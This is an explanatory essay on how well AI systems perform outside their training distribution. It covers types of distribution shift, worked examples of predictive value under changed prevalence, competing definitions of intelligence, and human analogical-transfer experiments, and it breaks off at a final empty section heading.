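# Transfer and robustness of AI systems outside their training contexts

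## What it means to work outside the training context

Most AI systems in use today learn from examples. Developers gather many cases, adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit them, and then use the model on new cases. A spam filter learns from last year's mail and sorts this year's. A program that reads chest X-rays learns from one hospital's files and may end up in another hospital. Two properties describe how well such a system works outside its training context. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change but the task stays the same. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one thing on performance at another, and psychologists have argued about it in people for more than a century. Both raise the question of whether intelligence consists of having knowledge or of applying it to suit the situation.

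### What a held-out score measures

*Training* is the process of adjusting a model using examples. The *training distribution* is the range of situations those examples come from, including how often each situation occurs. If one in ten thousand of a driving model's training examples shows a snowy road, snow is part of its training distribution, but a very small part.

A good fit to the training examples proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and score the finished model on the part they held back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its rise to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded much early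 AI research and heard many promises about it. In the late 1980s the agency settled on concrete problems, public training data and scoring on unseen cases, which finally gave it a way to tell whether a project was making progress.

The quantity behind the score has an exact definition. Take a model f, inputs x with right answers y, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The test gives the average loss over the n held-out cases:

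empirical error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know a model's expected error, which is its average loss over an endless supply of fresh cases. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the empirical error is a fair estimate of it if the held-out data played no part in building the model, the cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. But the endless supply comes from the same distribution as the test cases, and since a single split produced both the test and the training data, that is the training distribution. On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, current methods get about 99.87% right. That figure estimates accuracy on more digits like those in MNIST, not on, for example, addresses on wet parcels.

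*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the situations a system meets later. Cases from the same distribution as the training examples are *in-distribution*, and cases from a different one are *out-of-distribution*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts the problem in one line:

error in use = error on the training distribution + cost of the shift

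Held-out testing estimates only the first term on the right. Zhao gives three reasons why the increase in error may be large even for a model with almost no error in its training context: the new inputs may fall in a region the training data did not cover, the right answers may follow a different rule, or the model may rely on a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. A held-out test cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue works on the test data too. It also cannot distinguish between models that fit all the available data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, a situation known as underspecification.

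A model's accuracy can fall sharply outside its training context. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O’Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a model that Tabak and colleagues trained to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, using over three million images from 18 studies across the United States. The model was right about 97% of the time within its training domain, but its accuracy fell to as low as about 36% on other collections from the same region. The 36% is the worst result, not a typical one, but it could not have been predicted from the 97% figure.

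### Three ways for a distribution to shift

A training distribution gives the probability P(x, y) of meeting input x together with right answer y. It splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The correct label for a cat is still "cat", but the cartoons don't look much like the training photographs.

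In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers changes, but cases with a given answer look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector that a clinic trains in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January, the unaltered detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify unclear cases as healthy.

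In *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for a soft drink. A translation system that learned one region's word will use the wrong one in another region, even though the drink is the same.

These kinds of shift are not fully separate. During an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, so a label shift also changes the probability of the answer given the input. It differs from concept shift because the disease still causes the same symptoms. Covariate and label shift can overlap too, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) has to add an assumption to its definitions to keep them apart. As a rough guide, the textbook suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the answer and label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

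A shift can change the labels and leave the inputs as they were. If every cat were relabeled "dog" overnight and every dog "cat", with the pictures unchanged, nobody could detect the change from the pictures, and no earlier training could prepare a model for it. Handling any shift requires assuming that something has stayed the same, and that assumption may be false.

Real cases are seldom so simple. The textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by differences in age, hormones, diet, drinking or exercise, but it would have been no use on real patients. Shift can also happen gradually, as when a shop's recommender keeps offering Santa hats well after Christmas. Using a model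 can also cause shift. If a lender finds that borrowers who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts lending on that basis, applicants will soon start wearing Oxfords without becoming any more able to repay.

### A detector that gets worse without changing

Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to illustrate with numbers. For example, a detector might flag 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of negative ones (its specificity). Its developers test it on 1,000 cases, half of them positive. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, 5% of whom are positive.

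| | Half positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 90% | 90% |

In the test, 450 of 500 alarms were right. In the clinic it is 45 of 140, or 32%. The detector treats each kind of case exactly as before, but there are now nineteen healthy people for every sick one, and a tenth of a large group outnumbers nine tenths of a small one. In general, with prevalence π (the share of cases that are positive), the share of alarms that are right is

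sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

which statisticians call the positive predictive value. The last row of the table is the awkward one. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so anyone who watched only that figure would see nothing wrong. (A broken detector that never raised an alarm would score 95% in the clinic.) Silence, meanwhile, has become more trustworthy: 855 of the 860 people without an alarm really are healthy, about 99%, against 90% in the test. Whether the detector has become worse depends on what the clinic wanted from it.

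The clinic can use the same arithmetic to work out what share of its patients are ill from the share who set off an alarm, which is 14%. The alarm rate would be 10% if everyone were healthy and 90% if everyone were ill, so the prevalence must be (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%. Lipton and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of possible answers and use the result to correct the model without new labels, though this works only if the shift is a label shift.

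A medical model's positive results can be less reliable where the disease is rarer. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* describes a model that detects a blood cancer with 88.5% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity. In the study, 48.1% of patients had the disease, and 93% of the model's positive results were correct. The projected figure is 43% for a general haematology clinic with 5% prevalence and 13% for the general population, with 1% prevalence.

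These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting, and often they don't. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports on a model that detects an irregular heartbeat in heart traces. On one collection of recordings, it caught 58.3% of the cases with a specificity of 99.3%. On another, it caught 99.2% with a specificity of 89.7%. The two collections must have differed in more than prevalence. The loss calculated above is what to expect if nothing else gets worse.

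### Same task or new task

In all these examples, the task stayed the same, whether it was finding the disease or naming the animal. Robustness concerns changes of this kind. Its opposite is *brittleness*, a sharp loss of performance after a change that, to a person, leaves the task the same. Transfer involves a new task. It can be negative, as when a British driver's habit of looking right before pulling out becomes dangerous in France.

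The border between a change in distribution and a new task depends on what counts as a task, which the formal definitions do not settle. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that if a yes-or-no problem keeps its inputs but swaps its answers, only the distribution has changed, yet the new task is the opposite of the old one. A large enough concept shift is therefore a new task. This is why the definition of brittleness needs the clause about how a person sees the task. That clause relies on human judgement, and two people may disagree about whether reading a doctor's scrawl is the same task as reading print.

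Psychologists also classify transfer by distance. *Near transfer* is between very similar situations, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car built much like the old one. *Far transfer* is between situations that seem to have little in common, as when a chess player applies the idea of controlling the centre to a business negotiation. This division is useful but crude, because a new task can be close to the old one in some respects and remote in others. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of unresolved argument over far transfer to researchers comparing "apples and oranges", and classifies their studies along nine dimensions. A claim that a person or machine "transfers far" therefore means little unless it specifies the dimensions on which the tasks differ.

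### Narrow systems, and very broad ones

People usually call a system narrow when it does only one task or a few, such as playing chess. But a system can also be narrow within its one task, which is harder to notice because the task's name doesn't show it. The wildlife-camera model was an "animal recogniser" trained on three million examples, but its worst result suggests that it recognised animals only at particular sites. A system is narrow in this sense when its training data covers less variation than it will meet in use. More examples don't help if they repeat the same backgrounds and angles. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that for a task as open as spotting an animal in the wild, no test set can hold all the variation, so the only true test of a deployment uses data from that deployment. Theirs is an opinion piece, but this argument seems hard to refute.

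Large language models learn by predicting text from much of the internet, so they are familiar with a great deal that would be foreign to an older system. According to Zhao, this breadth makes many new situations less unfamiliar, but hardly anyone knows exactly what the training data contains, or therefore which situations it covers. A model may look robust because a test resembles its training text, or because that text included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. The user's prompt makes it harder still to say what counts as outside the training context, since a few worked examples in it act as a tiny training set. They can help the model do an unfamiliar task, or mislead it if they are badly chosen.

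One way to recover a clear boundary around the training context is to train a small model on controlled data, although the result is only a toy model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. The model read text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not also change how words were split into pieces. The study then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. The model had seen no typos in training, so changing that share controlled the size of the shift.

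Broad training data does not necessarily cover everything a model will encounter. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that the performance of language models can still drop abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. Part of its evidence comes from models trained on one domain at a time, rather than on text from across the internet, so the warning is better supported for small models than for the largest. For the largest models, tasks differ in how far they are from the training data, and people who did not train the model mostly have to guess how far. When one of these models fails, it may be hard to tell whether the task was unfamiliar or merely difficult.

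### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Researchers have studied these problems with very different methods, each with a trade-off. An experimenter who controls the training data can isolate a cause, but usually only in models cheap enough to train many times. A hospital can instead carry out external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or time that contributed nothing to its development. This shows how the model performs on real patients, but rarely which of the many differences from the development data caused a drop in performance.

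| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Is intelligence what a system knows, or how well it applies or extends what it knows? |
| Experiments on people | When do people carry over what they have learned, and when do they fail to? |
| Mathematical results | Under what assumptions does low error in one distribution guarantee low error in another? |
| Experiments that control training | Which features of the training data cause a model to fail elsewhere? |
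| Altered tests | Does a fixed model's score survive changes that should not matter? |
| Unfamiliar tasks | How well does a system do where its training gave it no ready answer? |
| Field records | How much performance do systems lose in new places, at later times and in everyday use? |
| Monitoring | Can operators notice a failure when the right answers come late or never? |

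## Is intelligence what a system knows or how it uses it?

The answer affects what developers should do about a system that fails outside its training context. If intelligence is mostly knowledge, developers should add the facts or examples the system lacked. If intelligence is the ability to apply knowledge to suit the situation, a system given more knowledge may still fail, only in situations less like its training. Researchers have defended both views for decades. The question is hard to settle partly because "applying knowledge" can mean several things, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

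### The case for knowledge

The knowledge view grew out of *expert systems*, programs that advise on a specialised task using rules their developers collected from human experts. One of the first, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how the number of structures Dendral had to consider for the formula C₂₀H₄₃N changed as its developers gave it more knowledge of chemistry.

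| Knowledge added at each step | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

None of these steps gave the program a better way of reasoning. The first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the rules for reading one kind of measurement removed all but one.

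Lenat and Feigenbaum generalized from such programs to what they called the *knowledge principle*, that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it has about that task. They thought only a small part of an expert's knowledge could carry over to other fields without losing most of its power. They also thought many useful jobs were narrow enough for a program to do competently with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules.

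A program must still decide which rule to use and when. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed, as a hypothesis, that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, and that a standard evaluator, the part of the program that carries out rules, can apply them like any other knowledge. Much of the later argument depends on this hypothesis.

The expert system MYCIN shows the strength and weakness of this approach. It advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In its intended use, it did better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease, according to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). But if a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would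 most likely have died of cholera long before then from untreated diarrhoea. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not for illness or death.

McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. MYCIN gave a reasonable answer about which antibiotic kills the bacteria, but a doctor would have known that the diarrhoea needed treating too. McCarthy conceded that a doctor using the program would probably look elsewhere for that treatment, so the program might have been safe enough for a doctor to use.

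Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed brittleness to a lack of knowledge. They describe expert systems as highly competent within their domain but failing abruptly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots has measles. People's competence also declines outside their expertise, but more gradually, because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can draw on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, and finally try switching the circuit off and on or hitting it.

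They therefore added the *breadth hypothesis*: to handle unexpected situations, an intelligent system needs increasingly general knowledge to fall back on, or knowledge of distant subjects from which to draw analogies. They admitted that the evidence for this was weaker than for the knowledge principle. They planned to write down what everybody knows, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. They estimated that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that the work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Lenat's project to do this, Cyc, went on for much longer than a decade. Language models have since picked up much of the same everyday knowledge from text, so the hypothesis is much easier to test now than in 1987.

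### Success in many environments

On the application side, the broadest definition is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They identify intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward, as a computer game responds to a player with a picture and a score. Their formula is

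Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, described as a rule that turns everything it has observed and done so far into its next action. μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward has a fixed upper limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so the weight is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20 bits.

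Every environment counts toward the score, but simple ones count most, so an agent that excels at one complicated game and fails at everything else scores almost nothing. The formula works as a definition but not as a practical test, because no general procedure can calculate K, and K's value depends somewhat on the programming language used to write the shortest program.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence contains no term for how an agent achieves its success. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one learned quickly and the other had all the answers from the start. The definition is about application in the sense that it counts only results in the world, but it leaves open whether those results come from knowledge or something else.

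### Efficiency in learning something new

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task, so a high score may reveal more about the developer's budget than about the system. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For one task and one course of training, the core of his measure is a ratio:

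skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that is missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. It is zero if whatever works on the examples also works on everything that comes later. *Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution the system had before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received during training, so repeating the same example adds little. The full formula averages this ratio over possible courses of training and over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each task by its importance. It also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so researchers can only approximate it.

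In a made-up example, two systems reach full skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. One started with little prior knowledge (0.1) and received a moderate amount of relevant experience (0.4). The other had most of the solution built in (0.7) and needed little experience (0.1). Dividing the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the second. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is considerably more intelligent.

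The denominator is hard to fill in because it is unclear how much prior knowledge to count. A child learning to stack blocks has a brain that evolution has prepared for edges, shapes and motion, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had already pointed out that newborns are far from blank slates. The amount is even harder to set for a language model, because few people know its training text in detail. Chollet's own set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, tries to avoid this problem by using tasks for which people and machines should have little specific preparation.

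Cattell (1963) drew a related distinction in people between *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated, and *fluid intelligence*, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. In his account, crystallised intelligence comes partly from using fluid intelligence to learn, so a large vocabulary is some evidence that its owner learns well. The same inference is much weaker for a machine, because its developers can install the vocabulary directly. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a proposal by thirty-three researchers to define human-level AI using a theory descended from Cattell's. When the researchers applied their own tests, they found a "jagged" profile, strong where a task depends on dense knowledge but badly deficient in other basic abilities, such as storing new long-term memories.

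Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as adaptation by a system with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to answer in time, and may at any moment face a task that nobody prepared it for. If it had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time, it could calculate the best answer, and on Wang's account it would not need intelligence. This definition excludes many systems that Legg and Hutter's formula would rank highly, including an ideal agent with unlimited computation.

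### Doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats intelligence as solving many problems with a few compact ideas that a system can easily modify and reuse. It contrasts this with *capability*, which is simply being able to do something. Its example of a compact idea is the inverse-square law. Light from a lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as bright. The same reasoning works for gravity, electric force and sound.

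A calculator has many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it can't detect similarities between them or alter one to make another. Krakauer and colleagues say that a gifted mathematician isn't a vast collection of calculators, and is usually rather poor at calculation. The mathematician does "more with less", while a system that handles more cases only by storing more procedures does "more with more".

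This is a different kind of efficiency from Chollet's. A system that quickly learns a thousand unrelated tricks would do well on Chollet's ratio, while one that takes years to arrive at a single idea covering a thousand cases would do well by Krakauer and colleagues' standard. They also mention speed and low energy use, but in their account an idea's value depends on how widely it applies.

Krakauer and colleagues offer some evidence from experiments in which people and monkeys learned arbitrary pairings of symbols. Both can work out by trial and error that the pairings belong to different contexts, and a similar pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. People, unlike monkeys, can also acquire that pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. They take this as a case of understanding reorganising a brain. The contrast seems real, but a person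 who follows the explanation already knows a language and has years of practice with instructions, so it could equally show how much knowledge quick understanding requires.

They call intelligence in this sense an unproven feature of language models. They also allow that there may be a great many problems that only brute force can solve, and that the models could be extremely useful for these.

### A machine that looks everything up

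In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a thought experiment that shows the difference between these definitions. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It may converse as well as its programmers, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

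Nobody could build Block's table. If a user could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 50 turns, it would need about 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's point is about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, such a table would get the same score as the agent it copies, because the formula depends only on behaviour. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the formula. Others will answer that a table covering every environment would be as useful as any mind, and that Block is relying on an intuition about something no one will ever meet. Chollet can accommodate the table more easily, because he treats it as a finished product and agrees with Block that the intelligence lies in the process that produced it. Krakauer and colleagues would consider the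 table an extreme case of "more with more".

A lookup table with an entry for every possibility is also a problem for the view that intelligence is knowledge. If only knowledge mattered, the machine that stored the most would be the most intelligent, and hardly anyone thinks so. Lenat and Feigenbaum have an answer, since they describe intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. Knowledge helps because it spares the system most of the search. The table saves no search overall, because its programmers had to go through the whole space to write it.

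A real lookup table covers a limited number of cases, and outside them it can behave differently from a rule. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, and another memorises all four combinations. Both are right every time in training. Over 1,000 new environments with one to four irrelevant bits, the agent with the rule had an average success of 1.00, compared with 0.54 for the agent with the table. This result depends on the rule staying true in every new environment. If a different bit had started to determine the right action, the agent with the rule would have failed as well.

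### Knowing when an idea applies

The inverse-square law describes how a voice fades in an open field but not in a long pipe, where the sound can't spread out. Someone who knows only the formula will apply it in both places. Recognising whether it applies takes knowledge of the particular case. This is the best argument for the view that intelligence is what a system knows, because apparent skill in using knowledge may itself be knowledge of when to use it.

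An old reply comes from Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if acting intelligently always meant first consulting a rule, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. At some point a person must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule. Lenat and Feigenbaum would agree that the chain has to stop, but in their account it ends with things the system already knows and an evaluator simple enough to need no intelligence. The two sides therefore disagree about how much intelligence it takes to apply knowledge. In an expert system, one could at least keep the evaluator fixed and change the rules, but in a trained neural network the same parameters both store knowledge and apply it, so it is far from obvious how to separate the two.

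Defining knowledge too broadly is also a danger. If every strategy, habit and knack counts as knowledge, the claim that intelligence is knowledge becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, directs the objection at Krakauer and colleagues in particular. He argues that people need knowledge of the subject both to notice that an analogy is available and to carry it out correctly. He cites experiments in which people failed to use a helpful analogy they had just read, and others in which experts did poorly after small changes in their own field. He concludes that experts mostly rely on large stores of specific patterns, and that when they look flexible, it is often because they have met so many variations that what seems new to an onlooker is familiar to them.

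If so, "more with less" is too high a standard, since it would exclude most human expertise. Kilov doesn't deny that the inverse-square law is a real case of what Krakauer and colleagues describe. He thinks such cases are rare, and that some of the people who seem to have a gift for them may have been lucky. If ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, he says, about ten will get fifteen or more heads by chance. (The correct figure is about 207, which helps his argument.)

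He then argues that if people call the surgeon and the chess master intelligent despite their narrow and brittle skill, they should, to be consistent, also call an artificial "archipelago of experts" generally intelligent. Such a system would consist of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principle.

One way to resist this is to reverse the consistency argument. One could conclude that much expert performance is capability, and keep the word "intelligence" for what people do when their expertise runs out. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point when they write that people don't mistake impressive abilities for intelligence. The drawback is that even clever people would then use intelligence only now and then.

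Luck may also explain who discovers a unifying idea without explaining why the idea remains useful afterwards. Very few people could have discovered the inverse-square law, but a school pupil can use it. Krakauer and colleagues describe human culture partly as a way of passing on such compact ideas.

Kilov's evidence has even less force against Chollet. It concerns how trained experts perform, and a surgeon whose skill doesn't carry over to a related operation may still have learned both operations quickly. Lenat and Feigenbaum pose a stronger challenge to him, because they hold that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. If they are right, learning efficiency comes largely from knowledge, which Chollet's ratio puts in the denominator. He could answer that knowledge belongs there because the ratio is meant to isolate whatever remains after accounting for it, though whether much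 remains is an empirical question.

The archipelago also has a practical difficulty, which Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out. They had hoped that joining hundreds of expert systems would produce something greater than the parts, but it didn't. Each system had simplified the world in its own way, so the "glue" between them had to grow larger and more sophisticated as their domains grew. Suppose someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A factory worker will see that the machine can still take large parts but that small ones might drop through. A scheduling program that treats the machine as a name on a list can't work this out, and a second program that knows about metal plates doesn't help unless something makes the first program call it. An archipelago needs a way to send each problem to the right island, and recognising which one is right is the problem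 the islands were supposed to solve. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to solve it with more knowledge, of the broad everyday sort.

### Odd errors and strange minds

So far the argument has taken human intelligence as its model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. Like Legg and Hutter, they connect intelligence with achieving many goals in many environments, but they argue that any way of combining the results into one number is arbitrary. There are too many possible goals and environments, and no correct list or set of weights. One model of intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different score. Legg and Hutter do have a principle for their weights, which is to give simpler environments more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that simplicity doesn't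 make an environment important, and it surely wouldn't for a hospital choosing a diagnostic program.

They also argue that every mind depends on its context. People function on a thin layer of one planet, and almost all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who has long criticised narrow views of intelligence, includes in it the ability to adapt to one's surroundings, change them, and choose better ones. A program that can recognise when a case is beyond its ability and pass it to someone else is choosing its environment in a small way. MYCIN could refuse a case involving a bacterium it had no information about, but it went ahead when given a case of cholera.

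Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning that it will combine abilities and failings in patterns people aren't used to, such as superhuman performance at one thing and an absurd mistake at something that looks easier. They conclude that an odd error, on its own, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and this would look ridiculous to a creature that didn't. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. Such scores may go along with other abilities in people, but they need not in AI systems.

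This seems right, and it blocks a quick argument that both enthusiasts and sceptics like to use, but it leaves open how many odd errors would be enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. If critics could never count any failure against a system, the claim that it is generally intelligent would mean very little. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition suggests a way to settle this, because it makes generality relative to the goals and environments of interest. Errors spread widely across that range count against a system's generality, while a single error does not.

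Users can also take little comfort from the argument. A driver needs to know whether the car will fail to recognise an overturned lorry again, and where else it might fail, not whether the failure disproves its general intelligence. People can design roads, forms and training courses to allow for human blind spots because these are well known and similar from person to person, but someone has to find a strange intelligence's blind spots before anyone can allow for them.

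### What each view predicts about transfer

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that proposed definitions of a vague word are more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong. A good definition should stay close to ordinary use, be exact and simple, and above all be *fruitful*, meaning that it leads to useful general statements. Carnap had found that scholars arguing over "probability" were talking about two separate concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency. People arguing over intelligence may also be talking about separate concepts. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is generally intelligent because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological testing or on learning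 new skills did not. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, but the result is hardly surprising, because these definitions measure different things.

The two views also lead to different predictions about transfer, which experiments can test. If the knowledge view is right, a system should do well in a new situation to the extent that it already knows what the situation requires. Adding the missing facts should repair the failure, and broader training should make performance fall less steeply as situations become less familiar. Evidence against this view would be a system that can state the relevant facts when asked but regularly fails to use them, or two systems with the same knowledge that differ greatly in how well they handle new situations. A defender could reply that the weaker system didn't know when to use the facts, but would then have to specify that missing knowledge and show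 that supplying it helps.

If Chollet is right, a high score on a familiar task should be a poor guide to how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar one, particularly if the score took an enormous amount of training. Such a system should need many examples again for the next task. Lenat and Feigenbaum would expect the heavily trained system to learn the next task faster because it already knows so much. Legg and Hutter's definition predicts less, because it defines intelligence as success across environments without explaining that success.

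A system that works as Krakauer and colleagues describe should show an all-or-nothing pattern. Once it has the compact idea, changes of names, numbers or setting shouldn't matter, and it should handle a family of new cases after a small adjustment or a short explanation. It should also fail consistently where the idea stops being true. On Kilov's account, both people and machines should improve case by case, and success on one version of a problem should be weak evidence of success on the next. Apparent leaps to distant subjects should often turn out to have precedents in the person's or machine's earlier experience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that a system's successes may not match what people find easy or hard, so a person's sense of which tasks are similar is a poor guide to where a machine will fail.

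## How well people transfer what they know

People are the usual standard for judging whether a machine transfers well. Psychologists have been testing human transfer since at least 1901, and people do worse than one might expect.

### The general and the tumour

In experiments reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and surgery is impossible. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path. A weak ray would harm neither. The students had to work out how the doctor could destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

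A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, both after prompting. (More of them did when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays", presumably because particles are easier to imagine dividing.)

Some of Gick and Holyoak's students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. The dictator has mined every road to it. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

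| What participants had | Found the solution, at least in part |
|---|---|
| No story (first experiment) | 0 of 10 |
| The story in front of them, and instructions to use it | 10 of 10 |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint that one might help | 11 of 12 |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 3 of 15 |
| One memorised story, no hint | 7 of 17 |

Even with instructions to use the story, three of the ten successful students in the first experiment needed a further reminder. The most revealing experiment used three stories, and Gick and Holyoak presented it as a memory test followed by a separate problem-solving task. Everyone memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, took a short break and then tried the tumour problem. The only difference between the groups was one sentence telling some participants that a story they had read might give them a hint. Three of the fifteen people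 who weren't told this succeeded, but two of them gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so probably only one made the connection unaided.

The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 parts, and people recalled about 32 on average with the hint and 34 without it. Since the hint was given at random, the people without it could presumably have applied the story just as well if they had seen that it was relevant.

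On the knowledge view, these people lacked only the knowledge of when to use the story, and the hint supplied it. But the hint also spared them most of the search, because they then knew that something useful existed and had only three stories to check. Gick and Holyoak point out that checking everything would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost any memory might help.

They also suggest that memorising a story may lead people to store it in too much detail to notice an abstract resemblance. But having the problem in mind first didn't help much. In another version, 20 people worked on the tumour problem before reading the story, and when they returned to the problem without a hint, only 7 found the solution.

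### Using an analogy once it is found

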